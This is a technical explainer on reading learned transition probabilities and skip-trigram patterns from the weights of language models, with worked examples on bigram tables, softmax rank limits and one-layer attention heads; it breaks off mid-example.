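# Reading Learned Transition Probabilities from the Weights of a Sequence Model

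## Background: transition probabilities and the parts of a sequence model

A sequence model is a function, now usually a neural network, that takes the beginning of a sequence and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. The best-known sequence models are language models, which work on text. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network, called parameters or weights, until the predictions are good. The trained weights hold a great deal of information about what tends to follow what, but they are not labeled. Reading learned transition probabilities from the weights means extracting that information in a form a person can inspect, such as a table or a graph.

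The items of the sequence are called tokens. In text, a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark; in artificial tasks, it may be a letter or a node of a graph. The model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary. Given a context, meaning the tokens so far, it outputs a next-token distribution, which assigns a probability to each token in the vocabulary. These probabilities add up to 1. *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's (2025) textbook on language processing, gives the example context "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully". A good model assigns a substantial probability to "blue" as the next word and almost none to "refrigerator".

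### Markov chains and transition tables

Suppose the next token depends on the current one and on nothing earlier. A process like this is a Markov chain: a set of states, with a fixed probability of moving from each state to each other state, however the process got there. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding paper of information theory, used such chains as rough models of English, and worked through a miniature source with three letters. Its transition table has a row for the current letter and a column for the next:

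| Current letter | next A | next B | next C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Each row adds up to 1. Shannon also drew the table as a weighted directed graph, with a node for each letter and an arrow for each nonzero cell:

```
A --0.8--> B     A --0.2--> C
B --0.5--> A     B --0.5--> B
C --0.5--> A     C --0.4--> B     C --0.1--> C
```

The diagram has seven arrows, two of which go from a state back to itself. The transitions from A to A and from B to C have no arrows because their probability is zero.

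These probabilities differ from the frequencies of the pairs. Half of all Cs are followed by an A, but only one pair in 27 is CA, because only two letters in 27 are C. A model trained on text from this source gets few examples of row C, and errors in that row add little to its training loss. A learned table is therefore likely to be less reliable in the rows for rare letters.

The simplest way to fill in the table for real text is to count pairs of adjacent tokens, called bigrams. A bigram model divides the count of each pair by the count of its first token. In a collection of 9,332 restaurant queries that Jurafsky and Martin use, the word "i" occurs 2,533 times and is followed by "want" 827 times, which gives a probability of 0.33. They print a table for eight words from the collection, and most of its cells are zero even though they chose words that go together.

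### The state is the whole context

A language model's prediction depends on far more than the current token. It is still a Markov chain, strictly speaking, provided one is generous about what counts as a state. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, take each possible context as a state. Every step appends a token, and once the context window is full it also drops the oldest one. The trouble is the number of rows. With a vocabulary of 50,000:

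| Tokens of context | Rows | Cells (50,000 per row) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 2.5 billion |
| 2 | 2.5 billion | 125 trillion |
| 3 | 125 trillion | 6.25 million trillion |

For a very small model, one can write out every transition probability. Zekri and colleagues trained a small GPT-like network on a string of 0s and 1s in which the previous three digits determined the next. There are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 contexts of up to three digits, so they prompted the network with each one and got a 14 × 14 table. For GPT-3, a language model from 2020, they estimated that the table would have about 10^9632 nonzero cells, far more than the roughly 5 × 10^11 tokens in the model's training text.

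Almost all of those contexts are gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) suggests that the number of valid ones is closer to T × b^(K−1), where T is the vocabulary size, K is the context length and b is the number of tokens that can sensibly follow a given token. If b were 100, an illustrative figure, there would be 500 million valid three-token contexts instead of 125 trillion. The count would still grow a hundredfold with each additional token.

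A token-to-token table summarizes a much larger object, and comparing a model with simple counting rules gives some idea of how good that summary can be. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) compared a language model with 160 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories, with rules based on counts in its training text. For each prediction, Nguyen picked the rule that came closest to the model's output after seeing that output. The best rule agreed with the model's top choice 30% of the time when the rules could use only one token of context, about 45% with two tokens, and 78% with seven. Because the rules were picked in hindsight, the 30% figure if anything overestimates how well the current token alone can predict the model's top choice.

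Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, found a looser but still substantial relation in eight models of up to about a billion parameters. They compared surprisals, the negative logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to the tokens that came next. The correlation between the models' surprisals and those of a bigram model ranged from 0.58 to 0.74, and was mostly lower in the larger models.

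The relation between a model's predictions and bigram probabilities also changes during training. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined 1,418 snapshots of language models, including Mamba and RWKV models, which work quite differently from the usual transformer. In all the models, the predictions came to resemble single-word frequencies first, then bigram probabilities, then the probabilities of longer and longer word sequences, while the resemblance to the shorter ones faded. The bigram statistics could still be in the weights by then, with computation later in the model correcting them, but one cannot tell from the outputs alone.

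### One token through a transformer

Most of the models discussed here are transformers, the standard architecture for language models. *Transformers* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) uses the example context "thanks for all the", where the model predicts the next word from the position of the last token, "the".

In their example, "the" is number 2224 in the vocabulary. The model looks up row 2224 of the embedding matrix W_E, which has a row for every token, and gets a vector of d numbers (d was 512 in the original transformer). Many models then add a vector that encodes the token's position. The result is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself; each layer reads from it and adds its output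 back.

A layer has two main parts. Attention comes first, and it is the only part that moves information between positions. It multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to make a query, a key and a value. For the token at position i it then computes:

```
score(i, j) = (query_i · key_j) / √d_k      for every position j up to i
weight(i, j) = softmax of the scores over j
output_i     = (sum over j of weight(i, j) × value_j) × W_O
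```

Here d_k is the length of the query and key vectors, and W_O is a fourth learned matrix that brings the result back to length d. The model compares the query of "the" with the keys of "thanks", "for", "all" and "the" itself, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. Several of these mechanisms, called heads, run in parallel with separate matrices. Without attention, the prediction at "the" can depend only on "the" and its position.

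The second part is the MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feedforward layer), which works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function such as setting every negative number to zero, and multiplies the result by another matrix. The intermediate vector is usually longer than the input vector. In the original design, it has 2,048 numbers and the input has 512. The nonlinear function makes the weights harder to read because it prevents the two matrices from being multiplied into one.

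(A step called layer normalisation rescales the vector before each part and once more at the very end. Analyses of small models often leave it out.)

After the last layer, of which there may be 12 or 96 or more, the model multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has a column for every token. Out comes one score per token, the logit. Softmax turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

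```
probability_k = e^(logit_k) / (sum over all tokens m of e^(logit_m))
```

Logits of 1.61, 1.39 and 0 have exponentials of 5, 4 and 1, which give the probabilities in row C of Shannon's table: 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Adding 7 to all three logits would multiply every exponential by the same factor and leave the probabilities unchanged. Each row of a logit table therefore contains an arbitrary additive constant, so comparing logits from different rows can be misleading.

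Softmax also never outputs an exact zero. A trained network can make the probability of C after B very low, but it cannot match the 0 in Shannon's table. Its transition graph therefore has an arrow between every pair of nodes, unless the person drawing it leaves out arrows whose probability is below a chosen cutoff.

### Loss, divergence and ablation

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss. For one prediction this is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next; the loss on a text is the average. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. On Shannon's source, giving the three letters equal probability gives a loss of ln 3, or 1.10 nats per letter. Using the letters' overall frequencies lowers the loss to 0.87, and using the full transition table lowers it to 0.65. No predictor can average less than 0.65 on this source, because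 that is its entropy, the uncertainty that remains even when the transition probabilities are known. For comparison, the model that Nguyen studied reached about 1.11 nats on held-out stories, a typical probability of about one third for the right token.

The gap between 0.87 and 0.65 is an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL divergence for short, which measures how far one distribution q is from another distribution p:

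```
KL(p || q) = sum over tokens of p × ln(p / q)
```

The KL divergence is zero when p and q are identical. *KL(p || q)* and *KL(q || p)* generally differ, and *KL(p || q)* is infinite if q assigns zero probability to an outcome that p allows. This is a problem for tables estimated from counts, which contain many zeros. Nguyen avoided it by using half the sum of the absolute differences instead. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) used KL divergence to follow language models through training. The average divergence between the models' predictions and the bigram distribution fell to a minimum early on and then rose again.

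Loss and divergence compare outputs. To find out which parts of the network produce an output, researchers use ablation, which means removing a component, or replacing its output with a fixed value, and seeing what changes. The simplest version, according to Elhage and colleagues, multiplies the component's activation by zero. Chang and Bergen point out a limit to this method. If the behaviour disappears, the component was necessary, but it may have done only one step and relied on the rest of the network for the others. If the behaviour survives, another component may have been doing the same thing. Testing whether a set of parts is sufficient requires running it with the others switched off.

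### Why the parameters are hard to read

Computers store each parameter as a floating-point number, which has a sign, a fixed number of significant binary digits, and an exponent that sets the scale. Values that don't fit in those digits are rounded, so in the common 32-bit format 0.1 becomes roughly 0.1000000015.

Rounding is not what makes a network hard to read. Large n-gram models, which apply the bigram idea to longer sequences, use much coarser rounding. According to Jurafsky and Martin, their builders normally store each probability in only 4 to 8 bits. The tables remain easy to read because each number belongs to a particular word after a particular context.

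The parameters are hard to interpret individually, however precisely they are stored. Each row of W_E corresponds to a token, but each column corresponds to one of several hundred dimensions with no assigned meaning. The probability of "fish" after "the" depends on a whole row of W_E, a whole column of W_U and everything in between, and most of those numbers also affect thousands of other transitions. The model's behaviour also doesn't determine the individual values, because applying the same rotation to all the matrices that read from or write to the residual stream changes the numbers but not the predictions.

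### Two graphs

"The graph inside the model" can mean the transition graph or the circuit. The nodes of the transition graph are tokens or states, and each arrow is labeled with a probability. The nodes of the circuit are parts of the network, such as attention heads, neurons or groups of parameters, and its arrows show which parts feed into which when the model computes a prediction. A transformer trained on Shannon's source would have a transition graph with three nodes, but its circuit might have dozens and need not resemble the triangle of A, B and C.

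You can know a model's transition probabilities without knowing how it computes them, and vice versa. The 14 × 14 table of Zekri and colleagues is a complete transition table, but it does not show how the network computes any single cell. Conversely, someone could establish that the first MLP is essential for predicting from the current token without knowing which tokens it favours after "the".

The terminology can also be confusing. Shannon uses "circuit" for a closed loop of arrows in the transition graph, which is unrelated to the modern sense of particular heads and layers that carry out identifiable steps. Chang and Bergen call what they find a "subnetwork" rather than a "circuit" because its parameters need not sit in such heads and layers.

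Whichever graph a researcher is looking for, they might read the network's weights, its activations (the vectors that pass through the network as it runs), or only its outputs. The 14 × 14 table came from outputs, so the same procedure would have worked on a network whose weights were secret.

Methods also differ in whether they need data. Multiplying two weight matrices requires no text, but measuring how an ablation changes the loss does, and the result may hold only for similar text.

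The last question is how the researcher checked the result. In an artificial task, the result can be compared with the true transition table, which was specified before training. For natural text, researchers usually compare it with counts from the training data, which can confirm that a recovered table is plausible but not that the network uses it. Nguyen calls the matching rules descriptions rather than explanations, because they fit a prediction after it has been made and cannot be used to predict beforehand which rule will fit. A faithful account must get both the computation and the outputs right. Checking the computation generally means changing something inside the network and seeing whether the predictions change as the account implies.

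## A model with no layers: one transition table from two matrices

A transformer with all its layers removed has only an embedding matrix W_E and an unembedding matrix W_U. It multiplies the current token's row of W_E by W_U to get its logits. Because it has no attention, it makes the same prediction after "the" wherever "the" occurs, so it can express only bigram statistics.

All its possible predictions fit in one table. With V tokens and d dimensions, W_E has V rows of d numbers and W_U has V columns of d numbers, which are the tokens' output vectors. The product W_E W_U is a V × V table of logits:

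```
logit(i → j) = (row i of W_E) · (column j of W_U)
```

Applying softmax to each row gives the transition probabilities. The whole extraction takes one matrix multiplication. (Elhage and colleagues write the product as W_U W_E because they treat vectors as columns. It is the same table, transposed.)

Deeper transformers also contain this product, as the direct path from embedding to unembedding that skips every layer. Their layers predict some of the bigrams too, so multiplying W_E by W_U is not enough to find the bigram statistics of a large language model. According to Elhage and colleagues, the direct path often covers bigrams that no general grammatical rule predicts, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

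### How training fills in the table

Start with a table whose cells can each take any value. Let f_i be the share of the training pairs that begin with token i, q_ij the fraction of those pairs in which j comes next, and p_ij the probability that the table currently gives to j after i. If l_ij is the logit in that cell, then ln p_ij is l_ij minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator, and row i adds this much to the average loss:

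```
loss_i = f_i × [ ln(sum over k of e^(l_ik)) − sum over j of q_ij × l_ij ]
```

Now vary a single logit, l_ij. The derivative of the logarithm is e^(l_ij) divided by the sum, which is p_ij itself. The derivative of the other sum is q_ij. Hence:

```
∂loss / ∂l_ij = f_i × (p_ij − q_ij)
```

Gradient descent moves each logit a small step against this derivative, up if the pair is more frequent in the corpus than the table predicts and down if it is less frequent. The movement stops only when p_ij equals q_ij in every cell. Small enough steps lead there because the loss is convex in the logits, so it has no local minima other than the global one. An unconstrained table therefore converges to the corpus frequencies, which one could also get by counting. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) gives the same formula for language models in general, with a row for each distinct context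 instead of each token.

The factor f_i is the row's count divided by the total, and it makes rare rows slow to learn. In Shannon's three-letter source, 9 letters in 27 are A and 2 in 27 are C. If all logits start at zero, every probability starts at 1/3. The gradient for A to B is then (9/27) × (1/3 − 0.8), or −0.156, and the gradient for C to A is (2/27) × (1/3 − 0.5), or −0.012. The first gradient is about thirteen times larger because A is 4.5 times as common as C and A to B starts 2.8 times as far from its target.

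The actual model has no separate cells to adjust. Training changes W_E and W_U, and each number in them affects many cells. By the chain rule, the embedding of token i moves by a weighted sum of the output vectors, with weights proportional to f_i × (q_ij − p_ij). As long as the model underestimates "Obama" after "Barack", that pair pulls the embedding of "Barack" toward the output vector of "Obama". (A transformer trained to find paths has a gradient of the same form, split between two tables.)

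### Three tokens in two dimensions

Two dimensions are enough to store a cycle from A to B to C and back to A, in which the right successor has probability 0.8 and the other two tokens have 0.1 each. The embeddings of A, B and C can be vectors of length 1 at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. The output vectors of B, C and A can then have length ln 4 ≈ 1.386 and point at 0, 120 and 240 degrees respectively.

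```
     embedding               output vector
A    1.000    0.000         −0.693   −1.200
B   −0.500    0.866          1.386    0.000
C   −0.500   −0.866         −0.693    1.200
```

The embedding of A points in the same direction as the output vector of B, so their dot product is 1.386. The other two output vectors are 120 degrees away from it, and the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so their logits are −0.693. The exponentials are 4, 0.5 and 0.5. Dividing by their sum, 5, gives 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The other two rows work the same way:

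| Current token | next A | next B | next C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.693 | 1.386 | −0.693 |
| B | −0.693 | −0.693 | 1.386 |
| C | 1.386 | −0.693 | −0.693 |

One dimension is not enough to represent the cycle. Each embedding and each output weight is then a single number, so the token with the largest output weight ranks first if the embedding is positive, and the token with the smallest ranks first if it is negative. The token with the middle weight can never rank first, but the cycle needs each of the three tokens to rank first after some token.

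Suppose the output weights are 1 for B, 0 for C and −1 for A. The best embedding for A is then about 1.34, which gives tolerable probabilities of 0.75 for B, 0.20 for C and 0.05 for A. After B, the correct next token is C, but the model can do no better than embed B as 0, which gives every token a probability of one third.

### Many pairs of matrices, one table

Rotating all six vectors of the two-dimensional solution by 90 degrees changes the embedding of A from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and the output vector of B from (1.386, 0) to (0, 1.386). The dot products stay the same, and so does the table. A suitable rotation can give the first cell of W_E any value between −1 and 1, so that value alone carries no information about A.

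Rotations are only a special case. For any invertible d × d matrix M:

```
(W_E M)(M⁻¹ W_U) = W_E W_U
```

M can stretch embeddings as well as rotate them, so the table doesn't determine the distances and angles between them either. For example, multiplying the first coordinate of each embedding by 10 and dividing the first coordinate of each output vector by 10 leaves the table unchanged, but shrinks the angle between the embeddings of B and C from 120 degrees to about 20. Someone who compared only embeddings might conclude that B and C behave almost identically, although their most likely successors are different.

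Each row of logits also has an arbitrary constant, and adding the same vector to every output vector can change it. In the example, adding (4, 0) to all three output vectors raises A's row by 4 and lowers B's and C's rows by 2 each.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) shows that the representations of models with the same predictions differ only by an invertible linear map and a common shift of the output vectors, given two conditions. The models must have the same number of dimensions, and in at least one of them both the embeddings and the differences between output vectors must span the whole space. The three-token example meets both conditions. It is better to compare two trained copies of it by their probability tables than by their matrices.

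### More tokens than dimensions

The rank of a table is the largest number of its rows such that none is a weighted sum of the others. W_E W_U has rank at most d. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and d = 512, the two matrices contain 51 million numbers, while the table of logits has 2.5 billion cells. At most 512 rows of the table can be independent, and every other row is a weighted sum of those.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, worked out what follows for the probabilities. The free constant in each row can change the rank by at most one. If the table of true log-probabilities has a rank above d + 1, the model must get at least one row wrong, however long it trains. (V − 1 dimensions are always enough for a table without zeros, which is why two sufficed for three tokens.)

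In *Bigram 3*, Liu tested this on the model described here, with separate embedding and unembedding matrices and nothing in between. The training data came from random transition tables with a known logit rank. With ten tokens and rank 3, the model reached the lowest possible loss once it had three dimensions. With 100 tokens and rank 20, the excess loss below 20 dimensions fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions.

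A trained model with too few dimensions to reproduce the corpus distribution can still match its *average output vector* exactly. Training stops moving the embedding of token i when the output vectors, weighted by the errors p_ij − q_ij, sum to zero. At that point, the average output vector is the same under the predicted and corpus distributions. In the one-dimensional example, the model's probabilities after A are 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, and the true ones are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The average output weight is 0.7 for both.

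It is less clear whether natural language has too high a rank for real models. Yang and colleagues suspected that it does because the likely next words vary so much with context. For example, "korea" often follows "north" in news about international politics but seldom in a textbook on American history. *Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) reports a measurement that seems to support them. For a table of next-token probabilities after four-token contexts, 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions halved the approximation error, but the error became negligible only after 10,000 to 15,000 dimensions.

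That measurement concerns probabilities, but the limit applies to logits, and the two can have very different ranks. A cycle through V tokens in which every step is certain has a probability table of rank V, yet logits of rank 2 can approximate it as closely as one likes. Godey and Artzi place the output vectors at distinct points on a circle, point each embedding at the successor it should favour, and choose the embedding's length to get the desired probability. This works for any number of tokens, but it controls only the top probability in each row. It can also need more precision than 32-bit floating-point numbers provide. With 50,000 evenly spaced tokens, a top probability of 0.8 needs logits of about 260 million that differ by 2, and 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are 16 apart.

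Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, directly fitted a logit table of rank 2,560 for about 84,000 contexts from the training text of the Pythia language models. The table matched the corpus frequencies far better than even the largest Pythia model did. Izzo leaves open whether this would hold for many more contexts. Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, prove that even a random output matrix allows accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of the most likely tokens. The rank limit is therefore probably less of an obstacle to recovering strong transitions than the number of dimensions suggests.

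Training can also fail to find a table that the matrices could represent. Godey and Artzi invented a language in which each sequence repeats a single symbol, so each token's only transition is to itself. They trained a transformer with 576 dimensions on it. With 16,384 symbols, the model repeated its symbol correctly in a sample they printed, but with 32,768 it did not. Once the vocabulary was large enough, no learning rate they tried worked properly. They argue that this happens because the errors p − q can point in nearly V independent directions, while the output layer passes at most d of them back to the rest of the network.

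### When a transition counts as an edge

Softmax never outputs zero, so a useful transition graph needs a cutoff to determine which arrows to keep. In the three-token example, a cutoff of 0.5 leaves the three arrows of the cycle, while a cutoff of 0.05 leaves all nine.

The cutoff should apply to probabilities, or to differences between logits in the same row, and not to raw logits. After the shift by (4, 0), the lowest logit in A's row is 3.307 and the highest in B's row is −0.614. A diagram that kept only the positive logits would have three arrows out of A and none out of B or C, even though the shift left the model's predictions unchanged.

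Training tends to separate the successors that occur in the data from those that don't. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) analyses gradient descent on the output matrix with fixed embeddings. Given enough dimensions, the logit differences between observed successors converge to the logarithms of their frequency ratios, while the weights grow without limit in a direction that pushes the probabilities of unobserved successors toward zero. Those probabilities never reach zero, so the best cutoff depends partly on when training stopped. A successor missing from the data may also be rare rather than impossible.

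Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, asked when a cutoff guarantees that every surviving transition is real. If the model never underestimates any token's log-probability by more than δ, it cannot overestimate any probability by more than 1 − e^(−δ), because the probabilities have to add up to 1. Any token to which the model assigns a probability above that value must therefore have a true probability greater than zero. This cutoff can also remove real transitions. If the model's probabilities may be too low by a factor of two, the cutoff is 0.5, and a node with three equally likely successors loses all its arrows.

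They also found a test that needs no cutoff, based on the matching averages described above. It checks whether any distribution with zero probability for a given token has the same average output vector as the model's prediction. If none does, the transition to that token is real, provided that training has reached its minimum. In the one-dimensional example, the average after A is 0.7. Without B, the average could not exceed 0, so the transition from A to B must be real. Without C, probabilities of 0.85 for B and 0.15 for A would also give 0.7, so the test cannot determine whether the transition from A to C is real.

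### A random walk around a circle

In *Bigram 1* (January 2026), Liu trained a small model on a walk around ten points, with steps to the left and right equally likely. The model used the same vectors for embedding and output, with one trainable matrix between them. Formally, that matrix belonged to an attention layer, but with one token of context, the token could attend only to itself. The transition table is still a product of two matrices. Liu measured perplexity, e raised to the power of the loss, which can be read as the number of equally likely options. The best possible value here is 2.

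With two dimensions, perplexity stalled at about 3. With four it reached 2, and four were also enough for 100 and 1,000 points.

Two dimensions are not enough, even though a circle fits in a plane, because the model has to rank both neighbours of a number above everything else. If the output vectors are ten points in a plane, their dot products with an embedding rank them by how far out they lie in the embedding's direction. For 0 and 2 to tie for first place after 1, the line between them must be an outer edge of the shape that the points enclose. The same goes for 2 and 4, 4 and 6, 6 and 8, and 8 and 0. Those five lines already close the shape, so the odd numbers can't be on its boundary, where they would need to be to rank first after even numbers.

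In principle, a third dimension avoids this problem. The points lie on a circle in their natural order, with an added coordinate that alternates between +1 and −1. The matrix in the middle reverses the sign of that coordinate's contribution. A point's logit for itself is then 1 − 1 = 0, its logit for each neighbour is 0.81 + 1 = 1.81, and no other logit exceeds 0.69. Scaling up all the logits brings the perplexity arbitrarily close to 2.

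Liu's *Bigram 2* reports something similar in trained models. In a successful four-dimensional model, the middle matrix had two directions with positive sign, along which neighbouring points had similar values, and two with negative sign, along which neighbours had opposite values. Success depended on the random starting weights. Six of twelve runs reached a perplexity of 2.00, all with two or three negative directions. The other six stuck at 2.10 to 2.13, each with only one negative direction.

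Liu also tried a walk that only goes right. Two-dimensional embeddings were enough to predict it perfectly, though their arrangement depended on the starting weights. One-way walks are harder than two-way walks for the one-layer attention model in *Towards Understanding Transformers in Learning Random Walks* (Shi and Cao, 2025), which sees the whole walk so far and has a full-size table in place of two thin matrices. Shi and Cao proved that for two-way walks the table converges, up to scale, to the true transition matrix. For one-way walks the model learns nothing if all weights start at zero and the context contains a whole number of laps. Every point then occurs equally often in the context, so attention that starts out evenly spread gives the same average whatever the walker's position.

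In Liu's *Bigram 4*, two dimensions were enough for a hand-built network that averages two softmax distributions, one for each direction of travel. (Yang and colleagues had proposed the same kind of averaging to get around the rank limit in language models.) When trained from random weights on 29 points, a network of the same form did not learn the circle in any of six runs.

Liu then fixed both middle matrices so that they reversed the sign of every vector. Training now produced what looked like a perfect ring, with a perplexity of 2.01, but the points were in the wrong order, with 9 across from 8 and 10 instead of between them. This ring still encodes the transitions correctly because, with the sign reversed, the model gives the highest probability to whatever lies most nearly opposite the current point. On a ring of 29, no point is exactly opposite another, so two points are equally close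 to opposite, and for 9 those two are 8 and 10.

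## A one-layer attention model: three-token patterns in the weights

An attention layer between the embedding and the unembedding lets the model use earlier tokens. For example, the layer can make "mind" more likely after "in" if "keep" occurred earlier in the text. Elhage and colleagues worked out what the weights of such a model contain. Their model has no MLP, and their derivation leaves out layer normalisation, biases and, at first, position.

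### Two tables for each head

The model adds the heads' outputs to the current token's embedding and multiplies the sum by W_U. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for the direct path and one for each head (t_i is the token at position i):

```
logits at i = D[t_i] + sum over heads h of
                       ( sum over j ≤ i of a_h(i, j) × O_h[t_j] )

D         = W_E W_U                    direct path
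S_h       = W_E W_Q W_K^T W_E^T        query-key table of head h
O_h       = W_E W_V W_O W_U            output table of head h
a_h(i, j) = softmax over j of S_h[t_i, t_j] / √d_k
```

D is the table from the model without layers. Each head adds two more tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary.

The query-key table determines where the head attends. Its rows are current tokens and its columns are earlier tokens, so a high value in row "in", column "keep" means that the head attends strongly from "in" back to "keep". The output table determines how attending to a token changes the prediction. Its rows are attended tokens and its columns are candidates for the next token, like a transition table of logits, except that the attended token may have occurred hundreds of positions earlier.

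A model with 12 heads therefore has 25 tables. The heads' tables have a tighter limit on rank than D does. Wong (2025) notes in *Paying Attention to Facts* that their rank cannot exceed the head's dimension, which is often 64 or 128.

### Skip-trigrams

One cell from each table makes a three-token pattern: if A occurred earlier and the current token is B, then C becomes more likely. Elhage and colleagues call this a skip-trigram and write it A … B C. To find examples, they picked a token A, then looked for the largest values in column A of the query-key table, which give B, and in row A of the output table, which give C. Some of what they found:

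| Earlier token (A) | Current token (B) | Next token (C) | Where the pattern comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep | in | mind | a set phrase |
| Israel | K | nes | the Knesset, Israel's parliament |
| Ralph | R | alph | a name that the tokenizer sometimes splits |
| lambda | `$\` | lambda | LaTeX, a typesetting language |
| nbsp | `>&` | nbsp | HTML |

The Ralph pattern exists because the tokenizer encodes "Ralph" as a single token when a space precedes it, but splits it into "R" and "alph" when there is no space, as at the start of a paragraph. The head attends from "R" back to the single-token name and predicts "alph".

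Most heads in the one-layer models mainly copy, meaning that an attended token raises its own logit. To detect copying without checking billions of cells, Elhage and colleagues used the eigenvalues of the output table. A positive eigenvalue corresponds to a combination of tokens that raises its own logits. A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, but by this measure 10 of the 12 heads in one model were copying heads. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) still bases its spectral analysis of a small model on the same two tables.

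Eigenvalues describe a table only on average. This output table for two tokens has the eigenvalues 1 and 4, both positive, yet X lowers its own logit:

| Attended token | next X | next Y |
|---|---|---|
| X | −1 | 2 |
| Y | −5 | 6 |

Ranking the current tokens B is also a problem, because each row of the query-key table, like each row of a logit table, contains an arbitrary constant. The order of the cells in column A therefore depends on how one normalises the rows, and Elhage and colleagues saw no clearly right way to do that.

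### Unwanted combinations

A head cannot give every combination of three tokens its own value, because the strength of a skip-trigram is the product of one factor that depends on A and B and another that depends on A and C.

Suppose that one head raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It has to attend to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and row "keep" of its output table has to favour both "mind" and "bay". If the attention is 0.75 in both cases and the output values are both 4, the result is:

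| Current token | Effect on "mind" | Effect on "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| in | +3 | +3 |
| at | +3 | +3 |

The head therefore also raises "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such by-products, which they call bugs. The number of bugs grows quickly with the number of phrases. For example, ten phrases that share a first word but differ in the other two would give 100 combinations, 90 of them unwanted.

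The direct path can suppress "bay" after "in", but it would do so in every text, with or without "keep". Two heads can avoid the bug if one attends to "keep" from "in" and the other from "at", but a small model has few heads. Elhage and colleagues think that accepting the bugs is probably a good trade, though they did not measure how much the bugs hurt the model's predictions. Anyone recovering transitions from the weights therefore cannot treat a pair of large cells as proof that the pattern occurred in the training text.

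Conversely, a model can predict something correctly although no cell records it. Wong constructed a head by hand for six facts: Bernard was born and lives in Singapore, Colin was born and lives in Malaysia, and Astrid was born in Singapore but lives in Malaysia. The input is a name and a relation, and the head gives half its attention to each. Its output table is:

| Attended token | Malaysia | Singapore |
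|---|---|---|
| Astrid | 0 | 0 |
| Bernard | 0 | 4 |
| Colin | 4 | 0 |
| born in | 0 | 2 |
| lives in | 2 | 0 |

For "Astrid born in", the average of the two rows is 0 for Malaysia and 1 for Singapore. For "Astrid lives in", it is 1 for Malaysia and 0 for Singapore. Both answers are right, but they come from the relation tokens, which act as defaults that the rows for Bernard and Colin can override, so searching the table for large values would reveal nothing about Astrid.

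### Earlier tokens compete for attention

A list of skip-trigrams does not fully describe a one-layer attention model. Each entry in the list adds a fixed amount whenever its tokens occur, but the model's attention weights add up to 1, so giving more weight to one token leaves less for the others. Elhage and colleagues are therefore wrong, taken literally, when they describe the model as an ensemble of a bigram model and several skip-trigram models and say that one can simply read the skip-trigrams off the tables. They do mention in an aside that the attention to one token depends on all the others.

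Suppose the current token is "at", and "keep" is the only token whose output row isn't all zeros. That row adds 4 to "bay". The scores from "at", after division by √d_k, are 0 for "at" itself, ln 3 for "keep" and ln 12 for "look", so softmax splits the attention among them 1 : 3 : 12.

| Context | Attention on "keep" | Effect on "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| keep … at | 3/4 | +3.00 |
| keep … look at | 3/16 | +0.75 |
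| keep … keep … at | 6/7 | +3.43 |

The output row for "look" is empty, so no skip-trigram involves it. But when "look" is in the context, the head multiplies the odds of "bay" by about 2 instead of about 20. A second "keep" adds only 0.43 to the log-odds of "bay", whereas summing a list of skip-trigrams would add another 3.

In general, the effect of one head on a next token C, when the current token is B, is a fraction:

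```
               sum over tokens A in the context of  e^s(B, A) × O[A, C]
effect on C =  --------------------------------------------------------
               sum over tokens A in the context of  e^s(B, A)
```

Here s(B, A) is the score after dividing by √d_k. The numerator is a list of skip-trigrams, with a fixed term for each token, but the denominator depends on the whole context.

If there is only one head, some list of skip-trigrams always picks the same top candidate as the model, despite the denominator. Multiplying the difference between two candidates' logits, direct path included, by the denominator doesn't change its sign, because the denominator is positive. The result is again a sum with one fixed term for each token in the context. However, the list's entries mix all three tables, and it gives the wrong probabilities.

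With two heads, the denominators differ, and there may be no such list. For example, a text might consist of "honest" or "liar", then "yes" or "no", then "means". The next token is "true" after "honest yes means" and "liar no means", and "false" after the other two combinations. These predictions are impossible if each earlier token adds a fixed amount to the lead of "true" over "false". The leads in the two "true" cases would have the same sum as the leads in the two "false" cases, because each pair of cases contains every word equally often, but the first sum must be positive and the second negative.

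Two heads can solve the task with these values, where "effect" means the change in the lead of "true" over "false":

| Attended token | Head 1 score | Head 1 effect | Head 2 score | Head 2 effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| honest | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| liar | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| yes | 5 | +4 | 5 | −4 |
| no | 5 | −4 | 5 | +4 |
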